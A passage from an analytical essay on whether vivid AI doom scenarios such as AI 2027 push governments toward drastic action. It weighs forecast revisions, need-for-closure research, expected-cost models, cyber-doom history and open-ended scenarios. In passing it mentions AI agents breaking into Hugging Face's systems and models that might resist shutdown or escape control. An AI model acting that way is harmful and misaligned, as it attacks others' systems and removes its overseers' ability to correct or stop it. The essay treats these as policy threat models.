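The interview is good evidence that AI 2027 got Vance's attention, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed a decision. Evidence of that would be something like an order or memo that cites the scenario as a reason, or an official who explains what he had planned before reading it and what he did afterwards. By September 2026 Vance was uneasy about some uses of AI, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. But he was speaking in religious terms on a Christian podcast, and nothing in the Axios report connects his unease with AI 2027.

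The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the scenario had far more influence. In late 2025, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that many of the scenario's talking points had resonated in Washington and that the country had built its national policy around the idea that AGI would arrive soon. His evidence is mostly that officials' statements resembled those in the scenario and on sympathetic podcasts. This evidence is weak because the idea had other sources. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as AI 2027 points out, and Washington had worried about competing with China for over a decade. The government could easily have adopted the same policy without AI 2027.

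Deregulation is also much closer to the scenario's race ending than to its slowdown ending. If the scenario did influence the administration, it may have done so in a direction its authors feared. A reader can take the theft of OpenBrain's model as a reason to slow down until security improves, or as a reason to get further ahead of China. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests he had competition with China in mind.

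AI 2027 shows that a long, detailed story can reach a senior official quickly, but not that vividness was the reason. AI 2027 also had a former OpenAI employee available for interviews, a popular blogger and good timing. We can't know whether the same forecasts would have reached an official as quickly if they had been published as a table. And because AI 2027 is the scenario people remember, a fair estimate of what vivid scenarios achieve would have to include the ones that no official ever opened.

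### The postponement

The authors soon began to revise their forecasts. Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, with finding problems in the statistical model behind the dates. In July 2025 the authors moved their forecast for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half in a note on the scenario's website. They also corrected a graph whose curve did not come from their model. In December they published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had.

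Marcus wrote his article when Kokotajlo acknowledged that his own expectations had slipped. Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods" (Marcus's phrase). Marcus concluded that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in President Trump's second term, and that both economic policy and AI policy needed rethinking.

The authors replied that people had misunderstood the original claim. On 22 November 2025 they added a note near the top of the scenario, saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland later said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, but that his most likely year had hardly changed and he still gave AGI a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027. Marcus had written that Kokotajlo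 now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade, but a median of 2030 puts the odds closer to even.

The defence is accurate, but the authors chose the title. Lifland admits that the name led people to focus on the year more than the team had anticipated. He adds that journalists attributed his numbers to Kokotajlo even though they were labelled as his next to the graph. A minister who remembers one thing about a scenario will probably remember the date, and she may feel misled when it changes, whatever was in the footnotes. Krishnan's reported anger suggests that this happened at the White House, though it is only one reaction, reported by a critic of the scenario. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't detect whether a vivid date that wins an official's attention later loses his trust.

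### Back to 2027

By November 2026 the authors had reversed direction. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research. AGI here means AI that is better than top experts at nearly every intellectual task. The dates are medians unless the table gives a probability.

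| When | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI in 2028. Lifland: a superhuman coder in 2030. |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo: an automated coder in 2029 and AGI in 2030. Lifland: 2032 and 2035. |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: an automated coder in mid-2028. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. |
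| November 2026 | All the authors: a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and AGI has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. |

The April change came from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. An official who rewrote her policy after each revision would have become less alarmed in late 2025 and more alarmed again within a year.

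In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. But the best score on a standard test of software repair was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent, and OpenAI's valuation was also below the forecast.

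By August the estimate had risen to roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75 percent, sixteen months of real time cover twelve months of the story. They considered the scenario's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate because Beijing had apparently not merged its AI companies into a single national effort. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

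The authors assigned these grades themselves, and the result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's score from 65 to 75 percent. Unlike most people who write or dismiss scenarios, they publish their full list of predictions, including the misses, so a critic can recalculate the score.

In August, AI was still speeding up AI research much less than in the scenario, whose plot depends on this measure more than any other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the combined score of Anthropic's models on a set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, or by about 29 points a year instead of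 15. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put overall progress at about 1.9 times its historical rate and attributed 80 percent of the increase to AI. AI's contribution alone would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up they put five months ahead of the scenario. The 50 percent speed-up in the story's early 2026 isn't comparable, because it counts only better algorithms, which they consider about half of all progress. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such an AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

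The new forecast therefore rests heavily on one report about one company, and METR removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but not all of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and advises making plans that work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is weak evidence about whether an automated researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field. This seems the stronger objection, since data from other fields may be slow to collect however good the researcher is.

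Marcus was right in 2025 that the authors had postponed their forecast, but they have since brought it forward again. His own forecast, that AGI would not arrive in 2027, can't be scored until the end of next year. Even then the score may be disputed, because since August the authors have forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. A missed date won't count against their forecast if governments or companies deliberately slow development down.

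### Fiction, advocacy or a test of policy

Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said such stories serve as marketing for AI companies that need investors to believe AGI is near. Every scenario contains invented events, so calling this one fiction is accurate but doesn't settle whether the trends behind it were sound. The marketing claim is plausible even though OpenBrain's product kills everyone in one ending, because the story still presents the product as the most powerful technology ever built.

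Other readers, some of them sympathetic, have called AI 2027 an advocacy document. The authors wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. But the story splits into two endings after a committee votes on whether to slow down, a red one in which almost everyone dies and a more hopeful green one. It would be hard to read both and not wish that the committee had voted to slow down. The story also describes the White House's actions in enough detail for an official to imagine taking them.

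Lifland says the team wrote the second ending because they wanted to work out what success would require, and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident in disaster than they were. They also tried to write a version in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but couldn't find one with believable international politics. The good outcome in the published version therefore depends partly on luck. The team doesn't believe that a three-month delay would be enough to make AI safe, though a minister could conclude that from the two endings.

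The second ending also doesn't offer readers a different timetable, because AI becomes superhuman at about the same speed in both. Lifland was pleased that many readers came away thinking this could happen quickly. If he is right about them, reading both endings may have made people surer of the assumption the endings share, an effect that earlier experiments on opposite scenarios did not test.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) followed AI 2027 with an explicit recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They state that the plan describes what should happen rather than what will. The scenario itself, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, sums up AI 2027 as a prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. By that description even the green ending was a bad one, which readers in 2025 could easily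 have missed. The November forecast mixes prediction and recommendation again, since it calls for an urgent pause in the same post as the new dates. People who believe those dates would naturally want a pause, but a sceptical official now has reason to wonder whether the dates or the wish for a pause came first.

AI Futures Project's best argument for scenarios is that writing a concrete one exposes weaknesses in a policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. For example, someone who wants America to win the race to AGI has to say what America would do with a one-year lead before China caught up. Advocates of making AI companies legally liable for harm have to explain how liability would help when a company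 with a Chinese rival two months behind is deciding whether to keep using a model it doesn't trust.

Their most convincing example is a mistake they made while planning their next scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they wrote that part, they realised that neither country could reliably check that the other had stopped, because much of the technology for verifying such a deal did not exist yet. They then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They say this also changed their priorities for the present, since a government that wants the option of a pause in two years has to start funding verification now.

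This improved the plan, although vividness had little to do with it. The authors found the gap by putting events in order, and a project manager with a chart of tasks and deadlines might have found it too. Asking what serves each actor's interests also misses decisions that leaders sometimes make out of pride or on a whim. The authors acknowledge that passing the test proves little, because a policy that works in one plausible story may fail in most others.

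They also warn that a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and that a busy official may not have time to read it. Writing a scenario can make people more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They consider anchoring on a single story the biggest danger, and recommend choosing policies that would also work in many other futures.

Most of the benefit they describe goes to the writers. By the time a minister reads the finished version, the writers have already found the missing verification programme and added it, so the plan looks smoother than it was. She would probably learn more by asking her staff to write one page on how their preferred policy succeeds, then looking for the step that depends on something nobody has built.

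## When does uncertainty about AI push leaders towards drastic action?

A minister who can't tolerate uncertainty about AI can escape it in two ways. She can make up her mind, for example by deciding that talk of catastrophe is hype, and stop looking at new evidence. Or she can act so that the question no longer arises, for example by ordering the largest data centres to shut down. The shutdown would be *preventive action*, a costly, hard-to-reverse step that removes a possible threat before anyone knows whether it is real.

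Making up one's mind and taking preventive action don't always go together. A minister who has decided that AI is harmless will do nothing, while one who is still unsure may shut the data centres because she thinks waiting is too dangerous. Preventive action depends more on possible losses and timing than on the wish for a firm answer, which psychologists have studied for decades. Even a leader who is comfortable with doubt can calculate that acting early is the better choice.

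### Seizing and freezing

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes the *need for closure*, the desire for a definite answer of any kind, as both a lasting trait and a state that a situation can bring on. It makes people want an answer as soon as possible, so they "seize" on early information. They also want to keep that answer, so they "freeze" on it and take in little that contradicts it. A minister in this state might read a scenario, adopt its timetable, and ignore a critic a few days later.

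The need for a firm answer grows when thinking is difficult or unpleasant. *Motivated Shield From Chronic Noise Environment*, a study of well-being at work, lists noise, fatigue and time pressure as causes. It also notes an exception: people may think more systematically if they believe only long effort will give them a firm answer. So a minister who badly wants certainty could order a proper inquiry instead of guessing.

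Reminders of a frightening event seem to increase the need for closure too. *Effects of Uncertainty on Support for Religious Extremism*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, summarises five studies by a team under Arie Kruglanski. In one, reminding people of the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised their scores on a need-for-closure questionnaire. In two others, people with higher scores supported tough counterterrorism policies more strongly, but this is only a correlation, and political outlook could explain it. The summary is inconsistent about another study, which looked at the leaders people prefer. People with a high need for closure preferred a decisive leader according to its list of findings, but an open-minded one according to its description of the method.

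Remembering an attack is very different from reading a story about the future, and no experiment appears to have tested whether reading an AI scenario raises the need for closure. The closest evidence on people with power comes from two samples of elite political actors. *Understanding responses to political conflict* (Golec de Zavala and Federico, 2004), which studied them, argues that a high need for closure goes with a preference for confrontation mainly in people who already think of conflict as hostile.

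In three later experiments, Golec de Zavala, Federico and colleagues tried to change how people thought about conflict. In one, they varied the description of a current political dispute. People with a high need for closure favoured more competitive strategies when led to think of conflict as hostile, but the link was not significant when people were led to think of cooperation. In the other two experiments, the researchers hid the relevant words in an unrelated word-recognition task. Priming of that kind has often failed to replicate, so the experiment with the descriptions is more convincing. If the result applies to AI, a briefing about a race with China would push the ministers who most want a definite answer towards confrontation, while a briefing about accidents that threaten both countries might not.

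The need for closure can also lead to inaction. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar–Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) attributes Israel's surprise at the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973 partly to senior intelligence officers who held fast to the accepted view that an attack was unlikely. On risk-taking, *The relationship between college students’ legal cognition and maladaptive risk-taking behaviors* notes that people with a high need for closure may be cautious if they mainly want to avoid uncertainty, or impulsive if they mainly want a quick decision. Knowing that a leader has a high need for closure may therefore help predict that she will stop weighing the alternatives early, but not which one she will choose.

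### The price of waiting

An invented example shows when drastic action makes sense for a leader who simply wants to keep the expected cost down. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a government 100 units. Drastic action, such as stopping every large training run, costs 20 and is certain to avert it. Monitoring costs 2. If the catastrophe is on its way, monitoring gives warning in time with probability *q*, and the government then pays 20 to act. If no warning comes in time, it loses 100. With *p* as the probability of catastrophe, the expected costs are:

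- Acting now: 20
- Ignoring the risk: 100p
- Monitoring: 2 + p[20q + 100(1 − q)]

If monitoring works 80 percent of the time, the part in square brackets is 16 + 20 = 36, so the expected loss from monitoring is 2 + 36p. That is less than the loss of 20 from acting now if p, the probability of catastrophe, is below 50 percent. If monitoring works only half the time, its expected loss is 2 + 60p, which is less than 20 only if p is below 30 percent.

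| Probability of catastrophe | Ignore | Act now | Monitor (works 80% of the time) | Monitor (works 50% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 20 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 16.4 | 26 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 23.6 | 38 |

If two governments both put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent, the one with good monitoring should keep watching and the one with poor monitoring should act.

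A story can therefore change the decision in more than one way. It might raise a minister's estimate of the danger from 40 to 55 percent, which raises the expected loss under even good monitoring to 21.8, slightly more than the loss from acting. Or it might leave her estimate at 40 percent but convince her that this is the last chance to act, because the next model will be too fast or too deceptive for any warning to help. If that lowers her *q* from 0.8 to 0.5, she should act even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Studies that only measure how likely people think a catastrophe is would miss the change in *q*.

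The size of the loss matters as well. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent (Scribner, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026). If the loss is set at 100, a 10 percent chance can't justify acting now, because the expected loss from ignoring the risk is only 10. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000, acting now is the better choice unless monitoring gives timely warning more than 98 percent of the time. A leader who accepts a loss figure that large has nearly made the decision before anyone discusses the odds.

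The example understates the risks of drastic action, since real measures can fail or cause disasters of their own. Suppose that stopping the training runs, now or later, also brings a 10 percent chance of a war with a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting rises from 20 to 30, and a government whose monitoring works half the time should now wait unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 43 percent, up from 30 percent. A leader who acts may also never find out whether she was right. If the chance of catastrophe was 40 percent, there was nothing to avert in six cases out of ten, and those cases look the same from the outside as a success.

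### Races, decisive leads and last chances

In a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that doomsday scenarios imply "a closing window of action". In the example, this means that *q*, the chance that monitoring works, is low and falling. Monitoring works only if somebody notices the danger and action at that point is still effective. If there is a 90 percent chance of noticing and a 55 percent chance that late action works, *q* is about 0.5. So a minister can't rebut a last-chance story just by showing that her inspectors are excellent at noticing danger.

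The most familiar of these stories is about a race, in which a rival company or country is about to build advanced AI first. It encourages leaders to launch a crash programme with public money, fewer safety checks and no time for public debate. In a related story, the winner also gains a lead that nobody can overcome. A warning would then be useless, because no response works once the lead is visible. Anyone who believes this has a reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories while an attack could still succeed.

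Stories about an imminent loss of control over AI can encourage governments to use emergency powers. If a model may soon be able to resist being switched off, a government can argue that it has to take over laboratories or close them before a court or parliament has looked at the evidence. The argument for such powers is that legislatures are slow. But much of the evidence would be secret, and the people who declare the emergency would gain powers they may not want to give back.

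Nobody has measured how much these stories influence real governments. In the informal test on a chat group, the story about China in effect set *q* to zero, and most participants still refused to strike. They may have thought an attack would fail or start a war, or they may have felt it was wrong regardless of the calculation.

The three stories also support conflicting actions. A crash programme to win the race leaves less time to check whether the model is safe, while a shutdown to keep control of AI may let a rival get ahead. A minister who has heard only one of these stories will probably underestimate the downsides of her drastic action.

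A story about an AI race can even help start one. Suppose two governments each see a 25 percent chance that the other will seize a decisive lead, and their monitoring works half the time. Watching costs each of them 2 + 60 × 0.25 = 17, less than the 20 a protective crash programme would cost, so both should wait. One of them starts a programme anyway, perhaps because a minister has read a frightening scenario. The other government raises its estimate to 40 percent, finds that watching now costs 26, and starts its own. The first government takes this as proof that the race was real. AI companies are in a similar position, which Scribner calls a prisoner's dilemma because everyone gains if all of them slow down, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind.

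### When delay is the reckless choice

Waiting can still be riskier than acting. At a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, a government whose monitoring works half the time expects to lose 26 by waiting and 20 by acting early. Late action may also bring larger losses than early action. Scribner concludes that the ways of averting disaster get harder to use as AI systems become more capable. If acting after a warning means a loss of 40 instead of 20, even a government whose monitoring works 80 percent of the time should act early once the chance of catastrophe passes about 35 percent, rather than 50.

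Dunn Cavelty's *Cyber threats* quotes the security scholar Barry Buzan on the same dilemma. A government that raises the alarm too easily risks paranoia, while one that is too hard to convince may fail to prepare for a major assault "until too late". Critics of doom stories usually stress the risk of paranoia, and the people who tell those stories usually stress the danger of preparing too late. But a government has to decide how much evidence it needs before raising the alarm, and an error in either direction can be disastrous.

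Monitoring also doesn't help if the people in charge ignore what it finds. Israel had an intelligence service to warn it in 1973, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack still surprised it. A minister who no longer questions her view that AI risk is hype has lowered her own *q*, however much she spends on testing models, and she probably won't know it.

Frightening scenarios can cause harmful delay. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) describes air power theorists who argued in the 1920s that modern industrial societies were so interdependent that bombing would quickly bring chaos and panic. The historian Tami Davis Biddle, whom Lawson cites, found that fear of massive German bombing strongly influenced Britain's decision not to enter the war sooner to stop Hitler. When the bombs did fall, they caused terrible suffering but not the predicted collapse. The mistaken scenario made leaders hesitate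 to take a drastic step that many people now think they took too late.

Anyone who claims that this is the last chance should therefore be able to explain why later action would fail. Better monitoring may be a good alternative to drastic action if the problem is that nobody would notice in time, but it doesn't help if nothing would work by then. In the first case, at a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the expected cost of watching from 20 to 12.8, so the government should be willing to pay up to 7.2 for the improvement.

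### Cyber-doom in Washington

American cybersecurity policy has a longer history of doom stories than AI does. Lawson uses "cyber-doom scenarios" to mean hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack brings down power, banking or transport, and sometimes civilisation with them. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who claimed to be able to shut down America with a million dollars and 20 people. In 2010 CNN broadcast a war game in which a worm spread among mobile phones and disrupted vital services. A book that year by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that wrecks the country's infrastructure in 15 minutes and kills thousands.

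Lawson argues that these stories present computer security as a matter of war and disaster, which encourages governments to rely on the military and on central control. The main examples are the creation of US Cyber Command and Senator Joseph Lieberman's proposal for an "Internet kill switch". The switch would have let the president cut American connections to the rest of the world during a large attack. Lawson describes it as "the means to destroy that which we fear to lose" and compares it to the blackouts that cities imposed on themselves during the Second World War.

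Lawson gives strong evidence that people cope better than the stories assume. A blackout in August 2003 affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some worried at first that it was terrorism. A sociologist who was in New York found no panic and no rise in crime, and saw residents directing traffic at junctions within minutes. The blackout lasted only two days and cost billions of dollars, so it doesn't show that an attack would be harmless. But it is a good reason to doubt stories in which a power cut leads directly to the end of social order.

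The evidence that the stories shaped policy is much weaker. The Defense Department ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, before CNN's war game and the book by Clarke and Knake, although similar stories had circulated since the 1990s. Large cyberattacks had hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and either could have persuaded officials without the stories. Congress never passed the kill switch. Lawson shows that the policies resemble the stories, but doesn't compare what officials planned before and after hearing them.

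An older case in the same paper suggests that real disasters may matter more. The US Navy had feared for years that amateur radio operators could block its messages or send false ones, and it wanted to ban them from its frequencies. It only succeeded in 1912, after reports that amateurs might have hampered the rescue of survivors from the *Titanic*. During the First World War, the government banned amateur broadcasting altogether.

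Lawson (2026) applies the same argument to AI companies in *The Day After 2*. In October 2026 Axios reported that the companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. They were also racing to educate members of Congress. Lawson sees an old pattern in which serious people's worry is taken as evidence of the threat, and the companies promote a policy response that would benefit them.

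The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but the comparison is limited. AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems by then, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. A rehearsal for the aftermath isn't drastic action, since it may simply leave a hospital or a bank better prepared to work without the internet.

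### Ronald Reagan and *The Day After*

The best-documented Cold War case of a story affecting a leader is *The Day After*, an American television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. A hundred million Americans watched it in November 1983. President Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast, and Lawson reports that he credited the film in his diary with helping to change his views on nuclear war.

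Reagan's diary entry from the time is better evidence than anything that exists for AI 2027. But it is evidence of a change in belief, and the effect on policy is harder to trace. New American nuclear missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast, as planned. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty to remove such missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union, so not much of the credit belongs to the film.

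The film seems to have made Reagan more wary of nuclear war rather than more willing to strike first. One likely reason is that the drastic action, launching missiles, was also what caused the catastrophe, so the film gave viewers no reason to want America to launch sooner. AI stories often include a drastic action, such as a strike on a rival or a ban, that seems less terrible than the disaster it would prevent. This explanation is a guess based on a single case, but it would account for why frightening stories sometimes lead to restraint and sometimes don't. Researchers could test it by varying only whether a story includes such an action.

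### Three visions with one turning point

Stories can also narrow the choice of policies by leaving some out. *The Stories We Govern By* compares three texts about AI. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction. Another is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised communities today.

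MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree about almost everything, but the study finds that all three describe a critical juncture, at which the future depends on one radical change. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, Andreessen wants markets free of interference, and DAIR wants power to shift to the communities that AI affects. Each text gives readers a reason to dismiss ordinary measures as inadequate or harmful. The study recommends choosing policies by their observable results instead, for example by monitoring how AI systems perform in use and changing their legal classification when they cause unexpected harm.

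The study examines only one text from each camp, so it can't show how common this way of thinking is. It also treats urgency as a belief in fate, though a group that calls for action thinks the future can change. Its favoured approach assumes that governments can see the results of a policy and then correct it, which MIRI denies is possible with superintelligence. In the cost example, the study assumes a high *q* and MIRI a low one, and comparing the texts can't show which is right. The off switch is also useful to people who aren't sure, because building one would let governments stop later if they had to, without stopping now.

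Other critics worry that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from existing problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that worst-case language distracts Britain from building resilience against the attacks it already faces. Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in what the public worries about, but neither Lennard nor Chatham House measures how officials divide their time.

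Bareis and colleagues write that the catastrophe narrative is already "materializing in policy decisions". They mention that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a public warning about extinction in a 2023 speech, and that a 2024 California bill would have required safety tests for advanced models. But the speech was not a policy decision, and the governor vetoed the bill. They also write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking. This is hard to believe, since Andreessen attacks people who hold such fears in his manifesto.

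### What governments and companies did in 2026

The table lists the main American measures and proposals that Scribner described in September 2026, ordered from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Status in September 2026 | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review, with government access to new models up to 30 days early | In place | Either side can stop taking part |
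| Pauses in some development at OpenAI and Anthropic | Over; work resumed with new safeguards | Work restarts, though the companies lose time |
| Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take two models offline | Issued in June; one model later returned with limits | The department can lift the order, but customers may have left |
| Binding federal rules, such as the proposed AI Guardrails Act | Before Congress | Congress has to change the law |
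| International slowdown | Companies have asked governments for a framework | Countries can leave, but may not regain lost ground or trust |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Proposal | A later Congress could repeal it, after years without the research |

The Commerce Department's order was drastic for Anthropic, but the government could ease it within weeks. A forceful measure isn't necessarily hard to undo, and a government that fears both catastrophe and overreaction should prefer forceful measures that are easy to lift. Scribner's list doesn't include a preventive attack, which would belong far below the last row of the table.

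Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. A government can repeal a ban, but it can't recall a superintelligent system that has escaped human control. People who believe such a system is close therefore see a permanent ban as the cautious choice, while people who think it is decades away see the ban as the irreversible mistake. The dispute can't be settled from the table, which covers only what it takes to undo the measures.

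Real incidents explain these measures better than stories do. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Scribner doesn't explain why the Commerce Department issued its June order, so that account isn't evidence that a doom scenario led to it. The clearest link between a warning and a political response is modest. After Anthropic researchers gave double-digit odds of AI destroying humanity, Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger. However, Hubinger's warning was a forecast rather than a story.

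In Scribner's account, the race with China is a reason not to slow American companies down. Someone who believes in that race may therefore both oppose a ban on superintelligence and support a crash programme, so counting the restrictions that governments adopt would miss the support a race story can create for crash programmes.

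## Do open-ended scenarios reduce the pressure for drastic action?

Stories that push leaders towards drastic action usually end with a specific event, such as a rival taking a decisive lead or a model escaping control. An *open-ended scenario* is a scenario or set of scenarios that deliberately leaves the main uncertainties unresolved. Reading one might make people feel less pressure to act drastically, but nobody appears to have tested this on AI scenarios. The hypothesis rests on reasoning and on experiments in other fields.

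Suppose a minister reads a scenario that stops in 2029 with the biggest questions about AI still open. If the hypothesis is right, this affects her in four steps:

1. She has no ending to prepare for, so she can't adopt its date or outcome as her own forecast.
2. She starts to see uncertainty as something she will have to manage for years, rather than a gap that somebody must fill before she can decide.
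3. Because she expects to learn more, she prefers policies that she can change later.
4. She feels less need to force an outcome with a permanent ban or a crash programme.

The third step is the weakest. Keeping options open helps a government only if it learns something useful while the options still exist. In the earlier cost example, *q*, the chance that monitoring gives a warning in time, must be high. A scenario that leaves open whether any warning will come gives the minister no reason to wait.

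### A story, a set of stories and a path that forks

One way to leave the future open is to tell a single story without a resolution. In *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a future in which AI keeps advancing for 10 to 15 years but the main questions about it stay unanswered. Leading researchers still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and economists can't tell whether productivity has gone up or down. Kelly isn't predicting this future and hopes it won't happen. He advises anyone living in it to treat goals as disposable hypotheses and to prefer decisions that create more options later.

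Kelly's scenario leaves the ending open, but in it nothing decisive happens for at least a decade. A minister who believes that timing has a good reason to wait because she expects to have plenty of time, not because the ending is open.

Another way is to publish several futures without ranking them. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. In one scenario, "Plateau", a shortage of good training data slows progress. The story splits in mid-2027, after a fictional company finishes an enormous training run. In one ending, the new model disappoints, investors leave, and AI becomes a cheap and useful everyday tool. In the other, the model works, a rival releases a similar one for anyone to download, and criminals use versions without safeguards for a wave of automated hacking.

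Each of CFG's ten stories has its own ending, so the set is open-ended only because it leaves open which one will happen. A minister who remembers only the hacking story has in effect read a single frightening scenario. CFG also ranks the possible futures to some extent, since one of its key takeaways is that futures without disruption are unlikely.

An unranked set of scenarios also goes out of date. CFG stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025. In one of them, "Plateau", progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up since October 2025, which is evidence against that scenario. Giving all five scenarios equal weight was a reasonable way to start a discussion in 2025, but doing so now would ignore what has happened since.

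A branching scenario deals with this problem by including *signposts*, observable events named in advance that would show which future is becoming more likely. RAND uses them in its "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario in the exercises as both a crisis for the players to handle and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. In one, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks the US government for help.

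A good signpost is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose an official thinks AI progress is equally likely to level off or speed up. She gives a huge training run a 70 percent chance of disappointing its makers if progress is levelling off, and a 10 percent chance if it is speeding up. If a run does disappoint, her probability that progress is levelling off should rise from 50 percent to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or about 88 percent. A public quarrel among researchers about whether AGI has arrived is a much weaker signpost. If the chance of a quarrel is 90 percent in one future and 80 percent in the other, seeing one should raise her probability of the first future from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

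Kelly lists ten signs that his future has arrived, but many are weak evidence for it. Lower trust in the media, more anxiety and later marriages could easily accompany a boom, a slump or a developing catastrophe.

### Testing policies in many futures

One method for turning open-ended scenarios into decisions is *robust decision making*. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes it as a way to reach better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test a proposed policy in many futures, find the ones in which it fails, then improve the policy and test it again.

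*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends using software to generate thousands of scenarios instead of preparing at length for the one to three most likely. This suits problems like flood defence, where engineers can model the effect of a higher wall. It is harder to do for AI because there is no agreed model of how a law would change what laboratories do. A ministry can still learn something from a small version of the exercise done on paper.

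In this example, a government faces three possible futures: AI progress levels off, continues quickly with people still in control, or continues quickly and people lose control. The government can leave companies alone, halt all large training runs now, or prepare by hiring inspectors and passing a law that allows a quick halt later. The losses in the table are invented, and lower numbers are better.

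| | Progress levels off | Fast, under control | Fast, control lost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave companies alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Halt now | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Prepare | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

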